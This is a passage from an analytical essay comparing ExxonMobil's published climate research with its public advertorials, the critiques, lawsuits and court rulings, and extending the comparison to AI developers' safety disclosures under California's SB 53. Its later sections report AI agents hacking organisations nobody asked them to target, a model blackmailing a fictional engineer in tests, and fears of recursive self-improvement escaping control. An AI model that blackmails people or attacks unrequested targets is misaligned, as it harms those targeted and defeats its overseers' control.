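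Some advertorials misled by emphasis, but others made plainly wrong claims. The 2000 advertorial "Unsettled Science", which also ran in the *Wall Street Journal*, used a graph of past sea temperatures to suggest that natural swings could explain recent warming. The data came from Lloyd Keigwin, a scientist at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, who had reconstructed the surface temperature of the Sargasso Sea, in the western North Atlantic. He called ExxonMobil's use of his work "very misleading". His results described one patch of ocean and had no bearing on whether humans were changing the climate. He said extending them to the whole globe was "something no responsible scientist would do".

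Mobil claimed in a 1996 advertorial that the cooling effect of particles from burning fuel offset the warming effect of greenhouse gases. The IPCC had rejected this a year earlier. Hoffert and Flannery, whose 1985 chapter was Exxon's science and not Mobil's, had also considered the idea there and found it unconvincing.

### How good the company's science was

If Exxon's scientists had only been guessing, the company could reasonably have told the public to wait for better evidence. The 2023 paper in *Science*, which found that most of their projections matched the temperatures that followed, is the main answer to that defence. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, the measure on which the 1985 chapter earned 99 per cent. In simplified form:

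skill = 1 − (error of the projection / error of assuming no change)

Suppose the earth warms by 0.20 °C a decade. A projection of 0.16 °C is wrong by 0.04 °C, while the no-change forecast is wrong by 0.20 °C, so the projection scores 1 − 0.04/0.20, or 80 per cent. A projection of 0.24 °C also scores 80 per cent. Any projection above 0.40 °C scores below zero, because the no-change forecast would have been closer.

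The company's scientists reported 16 projections, which had an average skill of 67 per cent. The 12 from models they had built or run themselves averaged 72 per cent. A separate assessment of 18 academic and government projections published between 1970 and 2007 found an average of 69 per cent. The company's scientists expected warming of 0.20 °C a decade, close to the 0.19 °C in the academic and government projections. The three scenarios that James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

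A projection may get the temperature right by luck, for instance if it overestimates future emissions but underestimates how strongly the climate responds to them. The researchers checked for this by comparing warming with the change in radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap. On that basis, 12 of the 16 projections agreed with what happened, and the average skill was again 67 per cent, and 75 per cent for the company's own models.

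Not every projection did well. The earliest, which Black took from outside research and showed to Exxon's managers in 1977, predicted far too much warming and scored below zero. The projection in the confidential 1982 briefing scored 82 per cent but narrowly failed a separate test of whether it matched the observed rate of warming within the margin of error. The scores for the latest projections are uncertain because those projections cover fewer years. One from 2003 scored 56 per cent, with a plausible range of 41 to 85.

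The comparison with outside scientists matters more than the high score for judging Exxon's honesty, because it shows that the company's researchers were as well informed as anyone else at the time. A high score shows that a forecast turned out to be right, which nobody could have known in 1985. Exxon's projections were also about as uncertain as independent ones (21 per cent either way, against 16), and their range excluded the possibility of no human-caused warming. In 2015 Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, said that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between 450 and 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide, because the models were "not that good". Exxon's 1982 projection implied a difference of 1.3 °C.

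Supran and colleagues go too far when they write, in 2023, that the company's scientists did not particularly emphasise uncertainty to managers. In 2017 two of them had written that Exxon's scientists tended to focus on the uncertainties, and that Black had stressed the weaknesses of climate models before showing his results. The 2017 account is the better guide to what managers heard because it describes what the scientists told them, while the 2023 statement relies on the error ranges around the projections.

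### ExxonMobil's objections

ExxonMobil attacked the 2017 study as soon as it appeared. The company said that sentences in two of the advertorials undercut the analysis, and that the researchers were motivated by money. In *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, Oreskes and Supran (2017) answered that both advertorials were already among the 187 documents and that Oreskes had received nothing for the work beyond her Harvard salary. The Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity, did pay for part of the study, as the paper disclosed.

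More substantial criticism came from Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University and an authority on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. ExxonMobil paid her to write a report, as she stated at the start of it, and filed it in a Texas court in March 2018. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*, she complained that the researchers had not chosen documents objectively or consistently across types, that the coding was not free of bias, and that they had no data on how the public received the messages. She also argued that they had made up their minds before they started. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* reported that one of them had announced a conclusion on Twitter in 2015.

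In October 2020 *Environmental Research Letters*, which had published the study, carried a critique by Vijay Swarup, ExxonMobil's vice president for research and development. His *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (Swarup 2020) drew on Neuendorf's report and added objections of his own, which Inside Climate News summarised in *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*. He said that the researchers had looked at a tiny share of the advertorials, selected by Greenpeace, and had blamed Exxon for what Mobil said before the merger.

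The journal printed a response by Supran and Oreskes (2020), *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, alongside Swarup's comment. They pointed out that Swarup had described Neuendorf's review as done at ExxonMobil's request without saying that ExxonMobil had paid for it. They called the review a "product defense strategy" and noted that no peer-reviewed journal had published it. Readers are entitled to know who paid, but payment does not make Neuendorf's arguments wrong. Two weeks later the researchers published a longer analysis that addressed the substance of her arguments.

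#### The choice of advertorials

Swarup said the study covered less than 3 per cent of the available advertorials, but that figure means little because most of the companies' advertorials had nothing to do with climate. The complaint about the source of the advertorials is fairer, since the researchers relied on a collection by PolluterWatch, a project of Greenpeace, which campaigns against ExxonMobil.

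Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, looked for advertisements that the original collection had missed. They searched a newspaper database for *New York Times* advertisements that named Exxon or Mobil and used any of 13 words such as "climate", "carbon" or "Kyoto", and separately searched Thursday advertisements for climate terms. With the original collection, this gave them 1,448 advertisements from 1924 to 2013. Eight research assistants did most of the work of removing irrelevant ones, and the two researchers coded the 267 that remained. Only 61, about 4 per cent of the 1,448, took a position on whether warming was real and human-caused.

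For 1989 to 2004, the period of the original study, the full search found 39 advertorials that took a position, 13 more than before. Of the 39, 28 expressed doubt, or 72 per cent, down from 81 per cent. The number acknowledging human-caused warming rose from three to eight. Subtracting the old counts from the new suggests that about seven of the 13 additional advertorials expressed doubt and five acknowledged the warming, though this is approximate because the researchers also revised some of their earlier coding. The Greenpeace collection therefore seems to have made the companies look somewhat worse than they were, but the effect was modest. The full search still found three and a half times as many advertorials expressing doubt as acknowledging the warming.

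#### Exxon and Mobil

The objection about the merger is stronger. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported an industry group's count that 25 of the original 36 advertorials predated ExxonMobil, which makes them Mobil's, but the papers and memos from those years were overwhelmingly Exxon's. The 2017 study called all three companies "ExxonMobil", although its references identified which company had placed each advertorial. Anyone who read the 83 per cent and the 81 per cent as one company contradicting itself would have been mistaken.

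Supran and Oreskes replied that ExxonMobil had inherited responsibility for both its predecessors. That may be right legally or ethically, but it does not show that any single company said one thing in journals and another in newspapers.

The addendum gives a better answer by counting only the advertorials that ExxonMobil ran itself. From 2000 to 2004, 16 of them took a position on human-caused warming, and 12 of those, or 75 per cent, expressed doubt. The sample is small, but by then one company was responsible for both the papers and the advertorials, and on this evidence it contradicted its own published science.

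The researchers themselves are not always careful to distinguish Exxon from Mobil. In their 2023 paper they call Lee Raymond the chief executive of Mobil in 1997, when he was running Exxon. The error weakens their case, because it attributes to Mobil a speech that is evidence of Exxon casting doubt on climate science before the merger.

They argue that before the merger Mobil also knew better than its advertorials suggested. A 1983 Mobil status report noted estimates that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the earth by 3 to 6 °F (1.7 to 3.3 °C) on average, and that melting ice could raise the sea by 15 to 20 feet. It warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. In the early 1990s Mobil's foundation gave $25,000 a year to Columbia University's earth sciences laboratory to improve a computer model of the climate. An internal budget proposal said that taking part was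 far more valuable to Mobil than "merely reading papers".

In 1995 Mobil helped write a primer on climate science for the Global Climate Coalition. The primer concluded that contrarian theories offered no convincing case against the standard account of greenhouse warming. Two years later Mobil wrote in an advertorial, "We still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play". This is good evidence that Mobil misled its readers. It is less relevant to whether publishing restrains a company, because the primer and the status report were internal documents, and Mobil had not published modelling like Exxon's.

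#### The coding

The American Spectator's *The #ExxonKnew Climate Change Smear Campaign* quotes Neuendorf as saying that the study lacks "reliability, validity, objectivity, generalizability, and replicability". The charges about reliability and replicability look weak. Supran and Oreskes reported high agreement between coders and published the quotations behind every decision, so critics could check and redo the coding. They also observed that Swarup had not challenged their findings about any of the 187 documents.

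The charge about objectivity is harder to dismiss. The researchers thanked a colleague for helping test the coding, but they made the decisions themselves, knowing which documents were advertorials and what they expected to find. Two coders who share a view can agree and both be wrong. The addendum did not solve this problem, because the assistants only judged whether an advertisement was relevant. Independent coders who had not seen the earlier results could settle the matter, ideally with the company's name removed from each text.

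One coding choice does seem to favour the researchers' conclusion. They counted a scientific paper as acknowledging human-caused warming even if the paper only took such warming for granted. Between 2005 and 2009, 14 of the 15 ExxonMobil advertorials that acknowledged warming did so in the same indirect way, mostly by discussing energy efficiency or new technology. The researchers coded these as acknowledgements too, but described them as ambiguous and stressed that none of them stated outright that climate change was real and human-caused. There is a reason to treat papers and advertorials differently, since newspaper readers may lack background that scientists reading a journal already have. Even so, the 83 per cent figure for the papers would have been lower if the researchers had applied the stricter standard to both.

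None of this comes close to reversing the main result. A skeptical coder might move several papers from "Acknowledge" to "No Position", but would struggle to find many that disputed human-caused warming. It would also be hard to interpret 28 advertorials that disputed it as saying something else.

### What the studies leave out

The content analysis covers only one newspaper, though Mobil and ExxonMobil advertised in at least eight others. It includes only some of the companies' speeches, leaves out television advertisements and shareholder reports, and omits most public statements by the outside groups that Exxon and ExxonMobil funded. Supran and Oreskes list examples of these messages in the addendum but do not count them. This is a serious gap for Exxon before the merger, because it spoke to the public mainly through Raymond and the groups it backed. Adding that material would probably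 make Exxon look worse.

The available internal documents are also only those that journalists, archivists and the company have released. Nobody outside ExxonMobil can tell how typical they are, but the company could settle the question by opening its files.

The scheme looks only for doubt, so it is not well suited to the company's later messages. Among the advertorials after 2004, 15 acknowledged warming and only three, all from 2007, expressed doubt about its reality or cause. *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) used software to compare the language of 180 documents and found that the company had shifted publicly to talking about climate "risk" and consumers' "demand" for energy. Such an advertisement could lead a reader to think that climate change was mainly a matter of customers' choices, even if it said nothing false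 about the science.

Neuendorf was right that the researchers had no data on how the public reacted. They showed that ExxonMobil made misleading statements and could put them before millions of people, but they did not test whether readers believed them. Supran and Oreskes come closest to such evidence by citing an experiment in which two other researchers, Cooper and Nownes, showed people a real ExxonMobil advertorial. It affected how important the participants thought the issue was, which is not the same as changing their minds about the science. Americans were also hearing doubts about climate change from politicians, other companies and the press, and these studies cannot separate the effect of ExxonMobil's advertorials from the rest.

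## The view that open publication answers the charge of deception

ExxonMobil denies that it ever misled anyone and defends itself with the same papers its critics cite. In October 2015, about a month after Inside Climate News began its series, ExxonMobil called the reporting "inaccurate and deliberately misleading" and pointed to more than 50 peer-reviewed publications. Its chief executive, Darren Woods, gave the fullest version of this defence to Congress six years later, in *Testimony of Darren W. Woods* (2021). He said that the company had never spread disinformation about the climate, and that everything it had known about climate science was also available to policymakers and the public.

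### What ExxonMobil can fairly claim

Exxon did publish climate research. Woods counted nearly 150 papers, some of them peer-reviewed, and said the IPCC had chosen company scientists as authors for each of its last five major assessments. Outside counts are similar in size. Supran and Oreskes found more peer-reviewed publications than the company claims, partly because they included chapters in government reports and books. The climate scientist Ricky Rood searched a standard index of scientific journals for climate publications and found 39 with an Exxon address and 54 with an ExxonMobil one. He did not check them all, and some may not be about climate, but he judged a few of the early ones to be mainstream climate research.

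Woods also argued that the company had no secret knowledge to hide. He pointed out that Black's 1977 memo drew entirely on published research. The critics' results support him, since the company's projections were only about as accurate as those academic and government scientists published.

Exxon's managers had even discussed whether to publish, and decided that they should. May (2016), in *The Exxon Climate Papers*, defended the company after reading 22 of its internal documents and as many of its scientists' publications as he could find. May is a climate sceptic who thinks nobody has proved that man-made warming is dangerous, but the passage he relies on most does not depend on that view. In 1982 Exxon staff thought the press might distort their results because of what the company sold, but they still recorded that "our ethical responsibility is to permit the publication of our research",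 and that doing otherwise would breach Exxon's principles on honesty. They also wanted the credentials to speak with authority on the subject.

May also points out that some of the published papers expressed doubt, which critics tend to overlook. In 2001 Kheshgi and a colleague, White, described a statistical method for testing whether humans were changing the climate. In their worked example, allowing for uncertainty about the effect of airborne particles would probably have led them to reject the idea that humans were responsible. Supran and Oreskes quote the same paper as an example of doubt. The example only illustrated a method, and one paper can hardly represent the rest, but a reader of the journals would not have found Exxon's scientists unanimous.

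### Opposing Kyoto without denying the science

Some of ExxonMobil's reasons for opposing the Kyoto Protocol had nothing to do with whether the earth was warming. The protocol limited the emissions of rich countries and left developing countries free to increase theirs. A company spokesman quoted in The Independent's *Exxon chief calls for Kyoto reality check* complained that it would "impose dramatic economic costs in the developed world" and fail to tackle emissions elsewhere. Someone could agree with him and still accept every projection in Flannery and Hoffert's 1985 chapter. Econlib's *Exxon and Climate Change*, which defends the company, cites a 1998 paper in which Tom Wigley, a climate scientist with no stake in oil, calculated that the protocol alone would slow warming only slightly.

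Kenneth Cohen, ExxonMobil's vice-president for public affairs, told the Guardian that people had mistaken opposition to Kyoto for opposition to climate change, and that he regretted it (Macalister 2007, *Exxon attacks Greenpeace but says it wants to save the planet*). The company says it has supported a carbon tax since 2009, with the revenue returned to the public. Woods told Congress that backing some climate policies and opposing others "is not tantamount to promoting climate disinformation".

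That is surely right as a general principle, but Exxon did not confine itself to cost and fairness. Steve Coll, who wrote a book about the company, said in a PBS interview, *Steve Coll* (2012), that most of the corporations fighting Kyoto argued on those grounds. Exxon's pamphlet *Global Climate Change Everyone's Debate* (1998) did cite a government study predicting lost jobs and production in six industries. But it began its complaint about exempting developing countries with "If burning fossil fuels proves to be a significant factor in global climate change". Exxon could have made that complaint without the "if", which was hard to defend after the IPCC's 1995 report.

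### Concealing, contradicting and drowning out

Exxon's leading critics do not accuse it of burying its research, as Supran and Oreskes stressed in 2017. The dispute is therefore about what a company owes the public after it publishes its research. The word "deception" covers three different charges.

ExxonMobil has much the stronger argument on the charge that it concealed its findings from outsiders. The 1982 briefing was confidential, but the science in it was not, and the group's own modelling was published in journals. Outsiders could not see how far managers had accepted the science. David Bookbinder, a lawyer for Colorado communities suing the industry, told Scientific American for its article *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming* that the 2023 study changed the accusation. He said Exxon had known that warming was real and had also been producing the same predictions as the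 scientists it was disparaging.

A company contradicts a finding if it tells the public something that cannot be true if the finding is. By this test, the defence fails for at least some statements, including the "Unsettled Science" advertorial. Woods testified that the company's public statements had been in line with the IPCC's since 1990, but a 2004 corporate report he cited as an example of candour undermines this. In it, ExxonMobil accepted that greenhouse gases might have significant effects, "although scientific evidence remains inconclusive". Three years earlier, the IPCC had attributed most of the warming of the past half-century to people. Woods's claim that the company knew no more than anyone else does not help, because by then everyone else in the field also knew that people had caused most of the warming.

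May replies that executives are free to disagree with their employees. Econlib's writer replies that the documents came from different employees who believed different things at different times. Both points weaken any claim about what "Exxon" privately believed, but they do less to defend the advertorials, which ExxonMobil ran in its own name. An executive who thought the company's scientists were mistaken could have told readers what the scientists had found and why he disagreed. ExxonMobil's use of Keigwin's Sargasso Sea graph was misleading whatever anyone at the company believed.

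A company drowns out a finding if it says nothing false but promotes other messages so heavily that few people hear of the finding. This is the hardest charge to prove or refute. Woods offers two ExxonMobil advertorials, from 2000 and 2002, as evidence of openness, because they referred to the risks of climate change. Critics compare these with the larger number that expressed doubt. But nobody has a rule for how prominently a company must publicize its own bad news, and ExxonMobil had no obligation to advertise its journal articles.

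In his 2002 letter to the ExxonMobil Board of Directors, Michael MacCracken accepted that people could hold all kinds of views about what to do to limit climate change, but wrote that "to be in opposition to the key scientific findings is rather appalling". Cohen's regret about Kyoto doesn't answer this charge, because Kyoto was a matter of policy.

### How the defence has fared in court

New York brought the first of these cases to reach trial, and lost. The state's attorney general had started by investigating what ExxonMobil knew about the climate, but the 2018 lawsuit was about what it told investors. ExxonMobil had said that it accounted for future climate rules by applying a "proxy cost", an assumed price on each tonne of carbon dioxide. The state alleged that the company used lower figures, or none, when it assessed particular projects, making them look safer than they were.

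In December 2019 Justice Barry Ostrager ruled that the state had not proved any material misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor. He accepted that the company had two figures because it used one to forecast energy demand and the other to estimate project costs. This was a bad defeat for the state, because New York's securities law, the Martin Act, does not require it to show that a company meant to deceive or that any investor relied on what the company said.

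The ruling did not settle the scientific question or the older charge of deception. Ostrager wrote that he was deciding "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case". ExxonMobil did not dispute before him that greenhouse gases contribute to climate change, and the state's claims concerned recent statements to investors, not the advertorials.

Other suits come closer to the critics' charge. Massachusetts sued ExxonMobil in October 2019, accusing it of deceiving both consumers and investors, and Connecticut and Delaware brought deception suits in 2020. The city of Boulder, Colorado, and Boulder County had sued ExxonMobil and the refiner Suncor in 2018. The companies spent years trying to move such cases to federal courts, where they expected judges to be more likely to dismiss them.

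#### When everyone already knew

Open publication can defeat a deception suit in two ways, even if the advertisements were false. Claimants usually have a fixed number of years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known of the wrong. A court may pause that period if the defendant hid the facts, but it has little reason to if the facts were public. Publication can also undermine the claim itself, because it is hard to show that a company hid something from people who already knew it.

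Both arguments have succeeded. In January 2024 a Delaware judge held that the state had brought its consumer fraud claims after the five-year deadline. She found that information about climate change and the dispute over it had been public for decades. In September 2025 a federal judge dismissed a racketeering suit by a group of Puerto Rican municipalities, also because it was filed too late.

New York City sued ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and the American Petroleum Institute, accusing them of making their products look greener than they were. In January 2025 a state judge dismissed the suit, partly because the city's arguments contradicted each other. The city had argued that consumers knew fossil fuels caused climate change and cared about it when they shopped, but also that the companies had deceived those consumers by not telling them about it.

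These rulings help ExxonMobil, but they do not show that its papers informed anyone. The Delaware judge relied on what the general public could have learned from all sources, and most of that came from governments, universities and the press. Public knowledge has not always protected defendants. The US surgeon general warned in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, and in 2006 a federal judge still found that the main cigarette makers had defrauded the public about the dangers for decades afterwards. An appeals court upheld most of her decision. The companies lost because they had worked to keep smokers in doubt about a danger that smokers could have looked up.

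#### Before the Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court heard *Suncor v. Boulder* on 5 October 2026 to decide whether federal law prevents a state court from hearing the allegations of deception. The justices did not go into the substance of those allegations, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026). Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, reported that the decision could determine the future of more than two dozen similar claims.

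National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* explains that the case for applying Colorado law is stronger if Boulder is suing over deceptive conduct that caused local injuries. If Boulder is really seeking damages for worldwide pollution, the Supreme Court's earlier decisions on pollution that crosses state lines become a serious obstacle. CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* reported that Justice Brett Kavanaugh cited four of those decisions, going back to 1972. The Trump administration supports the companies.

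Justice Elena Kagan asked why the Boulder case differed from the suits over tobacco and opioids, which states had brought under their own laws. The companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, answered that tobacco had involved a more traditional claim of misrepresentation and a more direct injury to consumers. "I'm waiting to see the distinction," Kagan said, noting that Boulder's complaint contained a good deal about misrepresentation (Woodruff 2026, *Will Boulder's climate lawsuit proceed?*).

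The court may also leave the substance of the case undecided. Several justices doubted that they could review the case before a trial, and Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn from it, so the other eight could split evenly. Either outcome would leave in place the Colorado Supreme Court's decision of May 2025, which let the suit go ahead. The case was still undecided on 20 November, according to Andrée, Christensen and Paul (2026) in *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules*.

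On 24 November a Washington state appeals official refused oil companies a quick review of a ruling that let a suit by two Native American tribes proceed. The tribes accuse the industry of playing down climate dangers for decades (Adlin 2026, *Oil Titans Lose Quick Appeal Bid In Wash. Tribal Climate Case*). Boulder's case has not reached a jury after eight years. If the companies win at the Supreme Court, they will probably win on the law of interstate pollution. Such a ruling would not settle whether their advertisements were honest, and it would have no obvious bearing on a deception suit against an AI developer.

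### The same defence for an AI developer

A frontier developer could say much of what Woods said, with more justification. It might publish evidence that its models are dangerous, accept that evidence, and still believe that a particular bill is badly drafted. Lawmakers write bad bills about real dangers, and the people who build a technology are often the first to notice the flaws. If developers had to support every bill that cited their warnings, they would have a good reason to stop publishing warnings.

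One way to tell whether a company is honestly objecting to a policy or contradicting its own research is to assume that its published finding is true and check whether its public argument still works. If the argument works only when the finding is false or doubtful, the company is contradicting its research, unless it has publicly explained why it no longer believes the finding.

Suppose a developer reports in a system card that its new model could help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus. A legislator then proposes that an agency with no biologists on its staff must license every model above a certain size within 30 days. The developer opposes the bill because size is a poor guide to danger, and asks for compulsory tests of dangerous abilities instead. If anything, the published finding strengthens the developer's argument.

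Now suppose the same developer pays for advertisements telling voters that AI-assisted weapons are science fiction and that the bill would solve a problem that does not exist. If the system card is right, those claims are false, and publishing the card on the company's website does not change that.

The test would clear ExxonMobil's spokesman, who objected to Kyoto's cost, but not the "Unsettled Science" advertorial. Lee Raymond's 1997 Beijing speech would pass in part. He could defend his view that a 20-year delay would matter little as a judgement about timing, but when he dismissed climate models, he was attacking the methods behind his own company's papers. The test cannot detect when a company drowns out its findings with other messages, so a developer that spent heavily on advertisements about medical breakthroughs and never mentioned the virus would pass.

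### What a published finding is worth in law

Exxon's papers had no particular legal force when they appeared, and decades passed before anyone used them against the company. California's disclosure law for frontier developers, SB 53, gives some published AI findings legal force from the day they come out.

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved, which they can do in a system card. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but these summaries are not automatically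 public. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

The law also forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about how well they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Only the state attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. That is a small sum for companies of this size, but a court finding that a company had misled the public about catastrophic risk might harm it much more through lost customers and trust.

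In effect, SB 53 prohibits a developer from concealing or contradicting its safety findings, within narrow limits, but not from drowning them out. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with making biological weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. Much of what safety papers report, including blackmail in a simulated office, may fall short of that, so a developer could contradict some of its own published research without breaking this law. The prohibition covers what the developer says and does not mention trade associations or campaign groups that it funds. Exxon relied heavily on such groups.

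No one seems to have been penalized under SB 53 so far. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. Until the attorney general brings a case, nobody can be sure how a court would interpret "misleading" or how broadly it would apply the good-faith exception.

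Developers could also challenge SB 53 on free-speech grounds. On 9 November 2026 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled on two of the state's climate disclosure laws. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California's Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* reports that the judges let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because such facts are closely connected to their business. But they blocked a law requiring reports on climate-related risks, which they thought probably violated the First Amendment. SB 53 requires disclosures similar to both. A developer's test results resemble the emissions figures, while its assessment of how a model might contribute to a catastrophe looks more like the risk report. The analogy is loose, since the court was not considering AI, but a developer that wanted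 to resist publishing could draw on the ruling.

#### A system card as evidence

A system card could matter in court even without SB 53. American courts generally exclude statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove that they are true, but they make an exception for an opponent's own statements. A person suing a developer could therefore normally put its system card before a jury. The card could show that the company knew of a danger when it released the model, which matters in claims that it failed to take care or to warn people. It could also show that the company said something false elsewhere.

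Connecticut's attorney general has collected this kind of evidence about oil companies. The key documents include Exxon (1978), a letter asking for a team that could carry bad news, Cohen's 1982 letter, and Mobil's 1983 status report. Cohen wrote that scientists unanimously agreed that warming of about 3 °C would significantly change the climate, including rainfall. The collection also includes a 1997 Mobil advertorial and ExxonMobil's "Unsettled Science". The internal documents became available only years after their writers had stopped working on the subject, whereas a system card is public from the start, with a date and the company's name on it.

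Suppose a developer reports that its agent blackmailed a fictional engineer in most test runs, and its sales staff then assure a bank that the agent could never act against its users. If the agent later leaks the bank's files, the bank's lawyers could contrast the report with the sales pitch. The developer would reply that the test was artificial and that the bank could have read the report. That argument defeated New York City, and it might well succeed against a bank with its own lawyers and engineers. It would be less persuasive against an ordinary customer, who is about as likely to read a long technical report on an AI model as newspaper readers in 2000 were to read the *Journal of the Atmospheric Sciences*.

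## The view that AI companies differ because their warnings are loud

Few customers will read a system card, but some heads of AI companies also tell general audiences that their industry's products could cause a catastrophe. Exxon did not warn the public in a way that anyone could follow. People who reject the Exxon comparison think this difference is decisive, because a voter who has never opened a safety paper can still hear about the danger from the person who runs the company.

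### Warnings from the top

Dario Amodei has warned about AI more often than most. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity would soon have "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to use it. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

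A few days earlier Anthropic had published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and the co-founder Jack Clark, about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. They thought this had not happened yet and might never happen, but Claude was already writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. They worried that the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could compound as models built their successors, "until we lose control of them".

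OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki made a similar case the same month, proposing an international organisation with the power to slow frontier AI development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and called for companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was helping to build itself, and that a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face attack had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wanted companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, developers in democratic countries to agree on limits to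 the pace of progress, and governments to seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

Altman promised the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace.

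Exxon's equivalent would have been for Lee Raymond to say in his 1990s speeches that the company's own scientists expected several degrees of warming and that governments should limit oil use.

AI companies differ less from the Exxon of the early 1980s, when the president of its research company could talk openly about a move away from fossil fuels. Exxon's managers began to promote doubt about climate science only after 1988, once government limits had become a real prospect. Congress has not yet passed a law to slow frontier AI, so nobody knows how the companies will talk when one is close to passing. Amodei (2026) has at least asked for such a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out five principles for one on 30 November, including speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

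### How far the companies differ

The replies to Amodei's September essay differed considerably in substance. Amodei had argued that some kinds of coordination between rivals would need government support, because competition law might forbid them. Altman answered that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, backed independent auditors, but he also wanted to spread the benefits of AI faster and warned against control by "a handful of entities". Musk replied in three words. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* noted that Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's for data centre capacity. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concluded that neither Altman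 nor Musk had endorsed the full plan.

Musk's xAI also scores badly on safety. It fell from fourth to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which Axios covered in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. It received a failing grade and did not answer the institute's survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Several reviewers had strong concerns about advanced AI, and the French developer Mistral complained that their method penalised companies that release their models openly. But neither point explains why Anthropic and xAI scored so differently.

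The companies also differed in how they disclosed their models' break-ins. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives a dated list. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Google reported on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies the previous May. Its report came after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked, and six days after Hassabis had praised Amodei's essay.

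OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted the others to search their own records or to admit what they already knew. If so, one company's disclosure put pressure on its rivals, which Exxon's papers never seem to have done. But Google's case looks more like the older pattern, in which a company keeps quiet until a reporter asks. The claim that AI companies are loud about danger applies mostly to Anthropic and, to a lesser degree, OpenAI.

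### Warnings as advertising, or as a bid for rules

Some critics think the warnings are a sales pitch, since a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay "also reads as a positioning statement". Tom's Hardware asked in *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* whether the June paper was "more marketing hype and bluster", and noted that a few weeks earlier Anthropic had called its Mythos model too powerful to release publicly.

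Others suspect that the warnings are meant to win rules that would burden rivals. The investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives in September. David Strom, in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), told readers that "you are not cynical enough" and argued that the regulation Amodei wants would rely on evaluators with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays a more general argument from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil. He thinks that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also objected that Amodei, who said a lot about controlling AI, said nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

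Amodei expected this, and wrote in September that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when people accused it of hype or of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulators. His November proposals also include measures that a company trying to protect itself would be unlikely to request. Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from liability for harm.

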